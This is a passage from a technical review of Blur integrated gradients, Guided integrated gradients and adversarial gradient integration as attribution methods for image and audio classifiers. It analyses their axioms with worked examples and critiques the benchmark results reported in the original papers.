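Running the network on blurred copies of the image is a simpler way to get the same curve, and it requires no gradients. This works because completeness holds for every stretch of the path, so the attributions collected between σ = 6 and σ = 3 sum to the confidence at σ = 3 minus the confidence at σ = 6. Blur IG also divides the change in confidence among the pixels at each scale, but the comparison of bridges and dogs does not test that division.

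An image of an eggnog carton gives some evidence on that division. Blur IG highlighted the label on the packaging, whereas random-baseline IG and Grad-CAM (which makes coarse maps from a late layer of the network) highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then tested containers of similar shape and colour without such a label, which the network classified as water jugs. The network's behaviour, rather than human expectations, therefore supports the Blur IG map. However, this is only one example, and they used other containers instead of removing the label from this one.

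### Is the blur path more natural?

If the images on a path look natural, a network that stops recognising the object should mistake it for something similar. Xu and colleagues tested this on 100 classes with 50 correctly classified images each. For every image, they recorded the last wrong label on the path before the network settled on the right one. They then measured this label's distance from the true one in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "Maltese" sits below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". The distance is the number of steps from both labels up to their closest common ancestor.

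The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. This advantage of 0.58 was only just significantly larger than 0.25 (t = 1.674, against a threshold of 1.660). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so the advantage is nearly three standard errors above zero. The advantage is probably real but small, since both paths pass through labels about nine steps away.

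WordNet is also an imperfect measure of what looks natural. For lemons, the most common last wrong label was "jackfruit" on the IG path and "ping-pong ball" on the blur path. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in the WordNet tree because both are fruits, but a ping-pong ball looks more like a lemon. For the junco, a small bird, the most common label on the IG path was "stingray", which seems a poor match by either standard. The test covers only the images on the path, so it doesn't show that the attributions are right.

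### Localization on photographs and retinas

Xu and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched regions that people had marked. For the Inception-v1 network, these regions were bounding boxes on 9,684 ImageNet photographs. For an Inception-v4 network that grades diabetic retinopathy, they were outlines of lesions on 141 retinal images. The F1 score in the table combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie in the marked region with the share of the marked region that the map highlights.

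| Method | Photographs, AUC | Photographs, F1 | Retinas, AUC | Retinas, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| IG, random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

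On photographs, Blur IG beat every version of IG, but its lead over the version with black and white baselines was only 0.009 in AUC, half of what IG gained by adding the white baseline to the black one. XRAI scored far higher than Blur IG. It pools attributions over image regions that do not depend on the network, so Xu and colleagues think its lead comes partly from trading faithfulness for visual coherence. They note that XRAI could just as well pool Blur IG attributions.

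The paper's conclusion that Blur IG does better on retinal images holds only for AUC. Its AUC is 0.003 higher than that of black-baseline IG on 141 images, and its F1 is lower than that of all three versions of IG.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the intended benefit of Blur IG with two retinal images. In one, random-baseline IG highlighted a bright spot on the optic disc caused by overexposure, while Blur IG highlighted only the lesions. In the other, both methods highlighted the abnormal new vessels on the optic disc, but IG also highlighted scattered spots with no clinical meaning. A doctor would prefer the Blur IG maps, but a network may well respond to a camera artifact, and someone debugging it would need to know that. Xu and colleagues do not report covering the bright spot and running the network again, which would have shown which map was right.

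### The violin

Blur IG also works on sound represented as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Xu and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises 635 kinds of audio events. As they blurred the spectrogram of a violin, the network's top prediction changed from violin to synthesizer and then to singing bowl, which both sound smoother than a violin. They take this as a sign that the path is natural.

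The network had tagged the clip as both "violin" and "music". The maps for the two labels differed, though they should have matched if the network was inferring "music" from the violin. For "violin", the total attribution was positive in the upper half of the pitch range and negative in the lower half, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "music", the signs were reversed. The pattern also appeared in the combined results for seven violin clips.

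The reported ratio for "music" is −33 to 1. If this also lists the high pitches first, the attributions for "music" have a negative sum, and by completeness the network's score for "music" was higher on the blurred spectrogram than on the sharp one. That would be odd for a clip tagged as music, so the two numbers may be in reverse order.

The contrast between the classes doesn't depend on the blur path, because high and low pitches are in different places in the spectrogram, and any attribution method can compare places. The theoretical case for the Gaussian is also weaker here, because it relies on the two axes being interchangeable, which time and pitch are not.

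### Does Blur IG need a baseline?

The Blur IG path starts at the most blurred version of the image, which serves as a baseline like any other in the completeness property. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present it as an advantage that Blur IG has no baseline to choose.

Even with unlimited blur, the final image depends on how the program treats the area outside the frame. If it treats that area as black, the image fades to black. If it mirrors the image at its borders, the image becomes a uniform picture in its average colour. With limited blur, the user must choose the maximum, and Xu and colleagues say only that it should be large enough to leave no information.

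This condition is hard to meet. Even at a maximum σ of 35, a pattern that goes from light to dark and back once across a 224-pixel image keeps about 62% of its contrast (ignoring the borders). For a linear model, Blur IG would then attribute to this pattern only 38% of what it contributes, because the rest is already in the baseline. If a classifier relies on a bright sky above dark ground, Blur IG would therefore attribute too little to that pattern.

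Other work explicitly treats the blurred image as a baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) lists it among several options for ordinary IG and uses a σ of 20 in its tests, a value it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Google Cloud's explanation service offers a similar option and cites Blur IG as the motivation, but it follows a straight line from the blurred image to the input. The user sets the maximum blur, and if they don't, the service uses a black baseline.

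A blurred start solves the problem of the black beetle, since black pixels differ from the blurred average and can receive attribution. The curved path also helps with pixels that have the same brightness at both ends. Suppose a 32-pixel stripe pattern adds 0.2 to a pixel's brightness and a 4-pixel pattern subtracts 0.2. The pixel has average brightness both in the original image and after complete blurring, so a straight line between the two gives it zero attribution. On the blur path, the coarse pattern returns first and lifts the pixel 0.18 above the average by α = 10, before the fine pattern pulls it back down. If the gradient differs between the rise and the fall, the pixel gets some attribution.

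### Shape over colour

Blur integrated gradients still has a blind spot, but it covers pixels that resemble their surroundings instead of black pixels. For example, blurring a uniform white disc with a radius of 20 pixels on a black background gives its centre a brightness of 1 − exp(−400/α), which is still 0.996 at α = 72. Over the range in which the network recognised the bridge and the dog, the centre changes by only 0.004, while a pixel just inside the edge changes by more than 0.5. For the same gradient, the edge pixel gets over a hundred times as much attribution as the centre.

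Xu and colleagues acknowledge the bias and illustrate it with a photograph of a baboon. IG highlights the animal's pink face and rear when the baseline is a grey version of the photograph, and the light parts when the baseline is black. Blur IG traces the head and limbs. The 2026 paper on Spectral IG likewise finds that Blur IG follows high-contrast edges and silhouettes.

Such maps are easy to read, and Xu and colleagues mention evidence that human vision uses similar filters. But the filtered image in the integral is the same for every network, so an outline in the map may show that the network relies on shape, or merely that the path changes the image most at its edges. A high localization score doesn't show which explanation is right, since a plain edge detector scored close to IG in the Guided IG experiments. Some scores based on the network's output, such as the SIC of Kapishnikov and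 colleagues, aren't neutral either, because they also start from a blurred image.

The limitation is clearest with colour. If a model outputs the average brightness of four pixels with values 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, IG with a black baseline gives them attributions of 0.225, 0.225, 0.025 and 0.025, which sum to the output of 0.5. Complete blurring with mirrored borders turns all four pixels into 0.5 and leaves the output unchanged, so the Blur IG attributions of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 sum to zero. The same happens with a classifier that recognises cows by the overall green of the picture. The most blurred image is already green, so Blur IG has almost no change in confidence to attribute to the meadow.

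## Guided integrated gradients

Guided integrated gradients (Guided IG) chooses the path using the network's gradients as well as the image and the baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues call such a path adaptive. It differs between networks and between classes, so the "dog" map and the "cat" map of one photograph generally come from two different series of images. The straight line and the blur path depend only on the image and the baseline, so each is the same for every network.

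Guided integrated gradients is designed to avoid places where the output is steep in directions unrelated to the prediction. In the abstract on Google's research site, Kapishnikov and colleagues describe these places as adversarial examples along the straight line. The path first reveals the pixels the network is least sensitive to and leaves those it is most sensitive to until last.

### The noise objective

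Kapishnikov and colleagues start from a measure of how noisy a path is:

ℓ_noise = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |(∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα)| dα.

Without the absolute value signs, this measure would be the sum of all attributions, which equals F(x) − F(x′) by completeness. The absolute values stop positive and negative contributions from cancelling, so the measure is always at least |F(x) − F(x′)|, and any excess comes from contributions that would cancel in the signed sum. For the ripple function, the straight line gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, twice the minimum of 1.

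The objective penalises only cancellation. For the function xy between (0, 0) and (1, 1), neither partial derivative is negative, so every monotone path scores exactly 1. A path that splits the total equally between x and y therefore scores the same as one that attributes all of it to x.

Finding the best path would require knowing the gradient everywhere in the input space. Even with only two possible values per pixel, there are 2^50,176 possible 224 by 224 images. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore use a greedy method, choosing the step that seems best based only on the gradient at the current point.

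### The greedy rule

The algorithm takes the number of steps as an input (200 in the paper's experiments) and works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and add up the distances that all pixels have to travel to reach their values in the input.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final value, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradient.
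4. Move the selected pixels towards the input, each by the same fraction of its remaining distance. Choose the fraction so that the total remaining distance falls by 1/200 of the original total.
5. Add to each selected pixel's attribution its gradient times the distance it has just moved.
6. If the selected pixels arrive before the step has covered its share of the distance, select the next 10% with the same gradient and continue. Otherwise go back to point 2, until the image equals the input.

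Suppose 1,000 pixels all go from 0 to 1 in 200 steps, so the pixel changes in each step add up to 5. Guided IG moves only 100 pixels in a step, so each of them moves by 0.05. On the straight line, with the same number of steps, all 1,000 pixels move by 0.005. Guided IG therefore moves its selected pixels about ten times as far per step, which makes the sum a coarser approximation to the integral.

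In the ideal version of the rule, the steps are infinitely small and only the feature with the smallest absolute gradient moves (tied features move together). Using more steps and a fraction below 10% brings the algorithm closer to this ideal.

Each pixel's value only moves towards its final value, so the path is monotone. Pixels that match the baseline never change, so they still get zero attribution, as in the black beetle example.

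### Through the ripple

The ideal rule works well on the ripple function, where the straight line did poorly. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). The second entry is smaller in absolute value, so y moves first while x stays at 0.

As y pulls ahead, the cosine in the gradient falls from 1, reaching 0 when y leads by π/200, or about 0.0157. The gradient there is (0.5, 0.5), so the two features are tied and both move. The lead stays at this value because x would have the smaller gradient and catch up if the lead grew, and y would have the smaller gradient if it shrank. The path therefore follows a line close to the diagonal, where the ripple contributes nothing to either feature's gradient. When y reaches 1, x is at 0.9843 and covers the remaining distance alone.

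| Stretch of the path | Attribution of x | Attribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| y moves ahead by 0.0157 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Both move along the channel | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| x catches up | 0.018 | 0 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The straight line gave attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. The noise measure falls from 2 to 1.007, almost the minimum, and the path stays within about 0.011 of the diagonal.

The algorithm needs very small steps to achieve this. With 200 steps, one feature moves by 0.01 at a time, which is nearly two thirds of the distance to the channel. The path then jumps back and forth across the channel, and the attributions are about 0.09 and −0.04, which sum to 0.05 instead of 1. The error is this large because the rule selects a feature at a point where its gradient is small, then multiplies that gradient by the whole step, although the gradient grows along the way. With 20,000 steps, the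 attributions are about 0.50 and 0.49. A completeness check detects this error, unlike the off-path gradient on the straight line, so it is worth running one when using Guided IG.

### When two features need each other

The greedy rule does much worse with features that matter only in combination. For F₁ = xy + 0.01x, the gradient is (y + 0.01, x). At (0, 0) this is (0.01, 0), so y moves first. The partial derivative with respect to y stays at zero while x is 0, so y moves all the way to 1 and receives no attribution. Then x moves with a partial derivative of 1.01 and receives the entire attribution.

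By the same argument, y receives all the attribution for F₂ = xy + 0.01y. The two functions differ by at most 0.01 between the baseline and the input, but the attribution switches entirely from x to y.

| Function | IG: x, y | Guided IG: x, y |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| xy + 0.01x | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.01, 0 |
| xy + 0.01y | 0.50, 0.51 | 0, 1.01 |
| xy − 0.01x + 0.02y | 0.49, 0.52 | −0.01, 1.02 |

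The lopsided result comes entirely from the greedy rule. Whichever feature moves first does so while its partner is still missing, and the one that moves last gets the credit for the combination. Minimizing noise doesn't require this, because F₁ has no negative slopes in the unit square. Its straight-line path already reaches the minimum of 1.01, and there is no noise to remove.

Suppose x stands for a cow and y for the grass under it. A classifier with the function F₁ needs both. Without the grass its score drops from 1.01 to 0.01, and without the cow it drops to 0. Guided IG would still show a bright cow on completely dark grass, because the classifier is very slightly more sensitive to the cow at the start of the path. That map would get a high localization score. This example doesn't show how often real networks behave this way.

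### Linearity fails

Linearity requires that the attributions for a sum of two functions equal the sum of their separate attributions. Integrating along any fixed path satisfies this, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Guided IG does not, because adding a function can change the path.

Adding G = −0.02x + 0.02y to F₁ shows that guided IG violates linearity. Guided IG gives (1.01, 0) for F₁ alone and (−0.02, 0.02) for G alone, so linearity would require (0.99, 0.02) for the sum. The sum is xy − 0.01x + 0.02y, and its gradient at the start is (−0.01, 0.02). Because x has the smaller absolute gradient, it moves first and receives an attribution of −0.01. Then y moves with a gradient of 1.02, so guided IG returns (−0.01, 1.02). The entries of both vectors sum to 1.01, so both satisfy completeness.

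With three or more classes, Guided IG can take a different path for each class, which matters when people compare classes. Softmax confidences always sum to 1, so a pixel's attributions for all the classes sum to 0 under IG, but not necessarily under Guided IG. Someone who wants to know why a network preferred "dog" to "wolf" should run the method on the difference between the two scores, since subtracting one class's attribution map from the other's can give a different answer.

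Multiplying the output by a constant is harmless. It rescales all gradients equally and leaves their order unchanged, so the path stays the same.

### The axioms that survive

Kapishnikov and colleagues show that Guided IG has several properties, but they do not list linearity among them and leave additivity to further study. Completeness holds because it doesn't depend on the shape of the path. It implies sensitivity(a), which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines as the requirement that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Sensitivity(b) requires zero attribution for a feature on which the function doesn't depend. Such a feature always has a gradient of zero, so it moves at the very beginning of the path and gets no attribution.

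Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they are built. Guided IG has this property because it uses only the gradients of the function.

Guided integrated gradients gives equal attributions to two interchangeable features, x and y, that start at the same value and end at the same value. Wherever x = y, their partial derivatives are equal, because a small increase in one has the same effect as a small increase in the other. The selection rule then selects either both features or neither, so they stay equal and move at the same speed. Since their gradients and movements are equal along the whole path, their attributions are equal. This symmetry holds only for the function used to build the path, while the straight line's symmetry holds for any function.

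The argument is correct but fragile, because it relies on exact ties. For xy, the features are tied and each gets an attribution of 1/2. Adding εx, for any ε > 0, changes the attributions to 1 + ε and 0. Rounding errors could also break such a tie. This may be why Singhi and Kumari, who reran several IG methods, got very different Guided IG maps on a GPU and on a CPU. In exact arithmetic, implementation invariance would rule out such a difference.

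They then compared the maps for an image and a JPEG-compressed copy of it, using the Inception-v3 network. The score was the negative logarithm of the squared change, so a higher score means that the map changed less. Guided IG scored 0.85, IG 2.62 and Blur IG 3.47. The squared change was thus about 6 times as large for Guided IG as for IG if the logarithm is natural, and about 60 times as large if it is base 10.

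The greedy rule also depends on units, although the noise objective does not. For xy + 0.01x + 0.02y, the rule moves x first and gives attributions of (0.01, 1.02). If we measure x in a unit ten times as large, the partial derivative with respect to x becomes ten times as large, so y moves first and the attributions become (1.01, 0.02). As with Blur IG, this hardly matters for photographs.

### Path length and speed

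Because no pixel's value ever reverses direction, the total change summed over all pixels is the same on the guided path as on the straight line, but the guided path's ordinary (Euclidean) length can be greater. For example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along two sides of the square covers a length of 2, compared with √2 along the diagonal. With N pixels, the guided path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line, or 224 times for a 224 by 224 image. It reaches this maximum when all pixels have equally far to go and move one at a time. If 10% of them move at any moment at equal speed, the factor is only √10, about 3.2.

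Guided IG takes longer to compute than IG because each step must finish before the starting point of the next is known. The images on IG's straight line are known in advance, so a GPU can process many of them at once. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports that, on a ResNet101 network with an A100 GPU, a step took 31.7 milliseconds with Guided IG, 9.4 with Blur IG and 1.6 with IG. At 200 steps, that is about 6.3 seconds for Guided IG and 0.3 for IG. The difference shrinks when there are many images to explain, because independent images can still be processed in parallel, as Kapishnikov and colleagues note.

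### Anchors

The noise objective doesn't keep the path close to the straight line, so a path that reveals the insensitive pixels first may pass through images unlike anything in the training data, where the gradients mean little. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, λ times the accumulated distance between the path and the straight line. Setting λ to zero removes this term, and a very large λ forces the path back onto the straight line.

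They approximate this by making the path pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line. K evenly spaced anchors divide the line into K + 1 segments. The greedy rule runs on each segment separately, and the resulting attributions are summed.

The two examples show a benefit and a drawback of anchors. For xy + 0.01x, a single anchor at (0.5, 0.5) helps a lot. In the second segment, y again moves first, but x is now at 0.5 instead of 0, so y receives an attribution of 0.25. For the ripple function, each anchor forces the path out of its channel and back onto the diagonal, which shifts another 0.01 of attribution from y to x.

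| Path | Ripple function: x, y | xy + 0.01x: x, y |
|---|---|---|
| No anchors | 0.51, 0.49 | 1.01, 0 |
| 20 anchors | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.53, 0.48 |
| 40 anchors | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| Straight line | 1.50, −0.50 | 0.51, 0.50 |

Adding anchors corrects how attribution is split between features that work together, but it also brings back the noise. No single number of anchors is right for both functions, and a user doesn't know which one the network resembles. Kapishnikov and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor may land in one of the steep regions the method is meant to avoid. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* and apply the greedy rule inside a generative model instead.

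### The closed-path test

Attribution methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network. Kapishnikov and colleagues take the true attribution to be the average over all possible paths, much like the Shapley value, and found a case where this average is known. If the paths start and end at the same image, the average is zero for every pixel, because following any loop backwards reverses the sign of each attribution.

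They took an image A and two random points B and C, and computed the attributions from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The closer the sum of the three maps is to zero at each pixel, the better. They ran 50 of these loops for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, 10,000 loops in total, and recorded the sum's mean squared deviation from zero.

| Network | IG | Guided IG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
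| MobileNet | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 |
| Inception | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 |
| ResNet | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 |

In the original units, before squaring, Guided IG's deviations were about half as large as those of IG.

A map with a low error can still be wrong. A method that attributed every change in output to the top left pixel would get a perfect score, because the output returns to its starting value at the end of the loop. The test also doesn't adjust for the size of the attributions, so a method with generally smaller ones has an advantage.

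Still, the test can distinguish between the two kinds of function above. On the loop from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then to (1, 0) and back, IG leaves an error of about 1 in each feature for the ripple function, while the ideal guided path leaves only 0.015. For xy + 0.01x, IG leaves an error of 0.5 and Guided IG an error of 1, so the test does penalise Guided IG for its lopsided splits. Guided IG still did better on all three networks, which suggests that canceling noise was the larger problem there, at least between the points that Kapishnikov and colleagues sampled.

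### Localization, with controls

For localization, they used about 4,000 ImageNet photographs per network, 5,000 photographs from the Open Images collection and 165 retinal images for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. They kept a natural photograph only if people had marked the object in it and the network ranked the right class among its top five. They included the plain edge detector as a control. For methods that need a baseline, the table gives the AUC with a black one.

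| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

On ImageNet, IG's AUC was only 0.045 higher than the edge detector's, while that of Guided IG without anchors was 0.102 higher. Guided IG also raised the AUC on the other two networks, from 0.629 to 0.705 on MobileNet and from 0.669 to 0.711 on ResNet. On Open Images, IG did worse than the edge detector, which Guided IG beat by only 0.024.

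Simpler changes to IG achieve a good part of Guided IG's gain. With an average of two random baselines instead of a black one, IG scored 0.689 on Inception and 0.600 on Open Images, compared with 0.722 and 0.607 for Guided IG without anchors. With SmoothGrad, which needs many more gradient computations, IG rose to 0.773 on Inception and Guided IG without anchors to 0.776. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad and Guided IG probably remove the same noise. Guided IG with 20 anchors still scored slightly higher with SmoothGrad, at 0.795.

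Pooling over image regions with XRAI gave similar results. With a black baseline, IG scored 0.765 and Guided IG without anchors scored 0.829. With two random baselines, both scored 0.843.

The ranking reverses on the retinal images. Without anchors, Guided IG scored an AUC of 0.619, below the edge detector and far below IG. It scored 0.850 with 10 anchors, 0.863 with 20 and 0.865 with 40. IG's straight line, the limit of infinitely many anchors, scored 0.833. On Inception, the AUC instead fell steadily from 0.712 without anchors to 0.690 with 40. Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that the method seems to rely on the anchors for retinas but don't explain why. Smoothing also hurt on the retinal images, lowering IG to 0.637, and they suggest that this dataset may favour sparser maps.

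The guided IG paper proposes 20 anchors as a reasonable default. This default was chosen using the same images as the scores, so the lead of 0.030 over IG on retinal images may be somewhat inflated. That lead was measured on 165 images and reported without error bars, and it disappears with two random baselines (0.792 against 0.791). No independent rerun has settled the matter. Singhi and Kumari gave up on reproducing localization scores for these methods because the original papers did not state which version of the ImageNet segmentation data they had used and provided no code for the scores.

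### Where the model disagrees with the masks

Kapishnikov and colleagues also computed the softmax information curve (SIC). The next table lists the SIC results and the localization scores for the same networks, with black and white baselines for IG and Guided IG.

| Method | Inception, AUC | Inception, SIC | Open Images, AUC | Open Images, SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.371 | 0.606 | 0.537 |
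| IG | 0.667 | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.738 | 0.516 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.706 | 0.551 | 0.634 | 0.734 |

On Open Images, maps from the free path agreed better with the human masks than maps from the straight line (0.625 against 0.572) but recovered the network's confidence less well (0.634 against 0.694). This would be expected if the free path moved attribution onto the object from surroundings that the network also uses, as in the cow example, but the scores alone can't establish that. On Inception, both scores improved over IG, but agreement with the masks was best with no anchors, while recovery of the network's confidence was best with 40.

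With 40 anchors, Guided IG beat IG on every score in the table. This is the paper's best evidence that an adaptive path can improve more than the look of the map, and it comes from the version whose path is closest to the straight line. The gain in SIC was 0.052 on Inception and 0.040 on Open Images. Kapishnikov and colleagues report no SIC for the retinal images, where anchors made the greatest difference.

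On ImageNet, coarser maps scored much higher than any path method on its own. Grad-CAM reached an SIC of 0.739 on Inception. Pooling over regions with XRAI raised IG to 0.736 and Guided IG with 40 anchors to 0.752. On Open Images, Grad-CAM scored only 0.662, while pooled IG reached 0.843 and pooled Guided IG reached 0.866. On both datasets, pooling the straight-line map raised the SIC by at least 0.149, roughly four times as much as changing the path did.

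## Adversarial gradient integration and counterfactual paths

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) uses an adversarial example as the baseline. This is a copy of the input altered slightly so that the network predicts a different class. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the network may label it "cat". The attributions then explain why the network predicts "dog" rather than "cat" for the original photograph, whereas with a black or blurred baseline they explain why it predicts "dog" rather than no particular class.

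Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) introduced adversarial gradient integration (AGI) in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* because they considered the usual baselines arbitrary. They saw no good reason to prefer a black image to white noise, since both lack a signal. An adversarial example depends on the network and the input, so nobody has to pick one by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues had advised against adversarial baselines because the attributions would reflect the peculiarities of the altered picture. AGI uses those peculiarities because they separate two classes for the network.

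Pan and colleagues would ideally lower the score of the predicted class until all classes were equally likely. In practice, the probability usually flows to one false class, and nobody controls which. They therefore aim at one chosen false class at a time and add up the results. (Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, later built a path that does aim for equal probabilities.)

### Climbing towards a rival class

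Let T be the network's confidence in the predicted class and R its confidence in a rival class. For each rival, AGI works as follows:

1. Start at the input and compute the gradients of T and R.
2. Move every pixel j by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises R: dⱼ = ε · sign(∂R/∂xⱼ).
3. Add −(∂T/∂xⱼ) · dⱼ to the pixel's attribution.
4. Repeat from the new image until the network predicts the rival class, or stop after m steps.

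The minus sign appears because the search runs from the input to the baseline, while attributions are measured from the baseline to the input. The final map is the sum of the maps for several randomly chosen false classes. In their experiments, Pan and colleagues used ε = 0.05, at most 20 steps and 20 of the 999 false classes in ImageNet. One image took about 15 seconds on an older graphics card, or less than a second when the false classes were processed in parallel.

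Each rival's path satisfies completeness if the steps are small, so its attributions sum to the drop in T between the input and that adversarial example. The summed map adds these drops together. If T falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on each of 20 paths, the attributions sum to 16, although a confidence can't exceed 1. The inflated total doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels.

### Is the path straight in feature space?

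Pan and colleagues accept that a good path should be short, because a detour may pick up information about other classes. But they want it to be short in feature space, the space of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The last layer is usually linear, so a class score has the same gradient everywhere in feature space, and steepest ascent there follows a straight line. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so the corresponding path through input space is a curve. Pan and colleagues argue that backpropagating the gradient to the pixels recovers this curve.

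The last step of the argument doesn't hold in general. Take two inputs, the features φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₂²/2, and the score φ₁ + φ₂. Steepest ascent in feature space raises both features at the same rate. In input space, however, the gradient is (1, x₂). Starting from (0, 1), steepest ascent reaches x₁ = t and x₂ = eᵗ at time t, so the features are t and e²ᵗ/2. They rise equally fast at first, but by t = 1 the second is rising more than seven times as fast as the first, so the path is curved in feature space too.

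Keeping only the sign of each gradient bends the path further. Pan and colleagues took the sign step from projected gradient descent, an adversarial attack, because it crosses the boundary between classes more easily. Their formal definition of adversarial gradient integration (AGI) uses the full gradient direction, so their algorithm follows a different path from the one they define.

### The assumed link to integrated gradients

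Softmax confidences sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. At any image, the gradient of the predicted class therefore equals minus the sum of the gradients of all false classes. From this, Pan and colleagues suggest that summing the AGI maps for all false classes should be equivalent to IG, though they assume this and don't prove it.

The gradient identity holds at a single image, but each AGI path visits different images. AGI also uses the rivals' gradients only to choose the path's direction, and it sums only the gradient of the predicted class. The relation as printed also has a minus sign in front of IG, so for a confident prediction the totals of its two sides have opposite signs: positive for AGI and negative for minus IG.

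### A sum of absolute gradients

With only two classes, the algorithm reduces to something much simpler. R is then 1 − T, so the two gradients are exactly opposite, and the step for pixel j is dⱼ = −ε · sign(∂T/∂xⱼ). The amount added to its attribution is

−(∂T/∂xⱼ) · dⱼ = ε · |∂T/∂xⱼ|.

AGI therefore sums absolute gradients along the path, so no attribution can be negative. It also drops IG's factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ), the pixel's distance from the baseline. This solves the black beetle problem, because a black pixel moves by ε like any other. Pan and colleagues show an image of an Indian elephant in shadow, where AGI highlights the dark body that IG misses.

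With more classes, each step still adds or subtracts exactly ε · |∂T/∂xⱼ|. It adds this amount if changing the pixel moves T and R in opposite directions, and subtracts it if T and R rise or fall together while some third class moves the other way.

A linear example shows what information the map loses. Let T = 0.61 + 0.3x − 0.1y and R = 1 − T. At the input (1, 1), T is 0.81. Each AGI step lowers x by 0.05 and raises y by 0.05, which lowers T by 0.02, so the prediction flips after 16 steps.

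| Method | Input (1, 1): x, y | Input (0, 0): x, y |
|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | 0.30, −0.10 | 0, 0 |
| AGI, ε = 0.05 | 0.24, 0.08 | 0.09, 0.03 |
| AGI with tiny unsigned steps | 0.28, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.01 |

The AGI attributions are in the ratio 3 to 1 for both inputs, the same as the ratio of the sizes of the two weights. The values of x and y affect only how many steps the search takes. The positive attribution for y is correct as a comparison with the adversarial example, where y is higher and T therefore lower. But it would mislead someone who wants to know whether y = 1 counts for or against the prediction. With steps that use the gradient itself instead of its sign, a pixel with a larger gradient also moves further, so its gradient counts twice and the ratio becomes 9 to 1.

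Step size also affects the attributions. On the ripple function, (x + y)/2 + 0.01 sin(100(x − y)), treated as T, the search starts at (1, 1) with a gradient of (1.5, −0.5) and moves to (0.95, 1.05). The gradient there is about (−0.34, 1.34), so the next step returns to (1, 1). After 20 steps, the search is still alternating between these two points. Each feature has an attribution of 0.92, for a total of 1.84, although the output is the same as at the start. The even split happens to be right. With extremely small steps, the prediction does flip, and x gets over 99% of the attribution.

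### What the scores owe to the path

Pan and colleagues tested AGI on 1,000 ImageNet images with two networks, InceptionV3 and ResNet152. They compared it with IG from a black baseline and with the plain gradient at the input, which uses no path. Their insertion test starts from a blank image.

| Method | InceptionV3, insertion | InceptionV3, deletion | ResNet152, insertion | ResNet152, deletion |
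|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 rival class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 rival classes | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 rival classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 rival classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI nearly doubles IG's insertion score, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it detects meaningful objects better. However, the plain gradient achieves 91% of that improvement on InceptionV3 and 60% on ResNet152. The plain gradient also beats AGI with up to ten rivals on InceptionV3, and a single adversarial path scores no better than the plain gradient on either network. This fits the derivation above, since the plain gradient and AGI both lack the distance factor. Dropping that factor seems to account for much of the gain. Most of the rest comes from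 adding up many paths, which may simply average out noise.

On deletion, AGI is worse than IG on both networks, and it gets worse as the number of rivals grows. Pan and colleagues discount this because all the scores are small and deleting pixels can itself create adversarial effects. That may be true, but it would also weaken any deletion result in AGI's favour. (Insertion and deletion can disagree because they reward different kinds of maps.)

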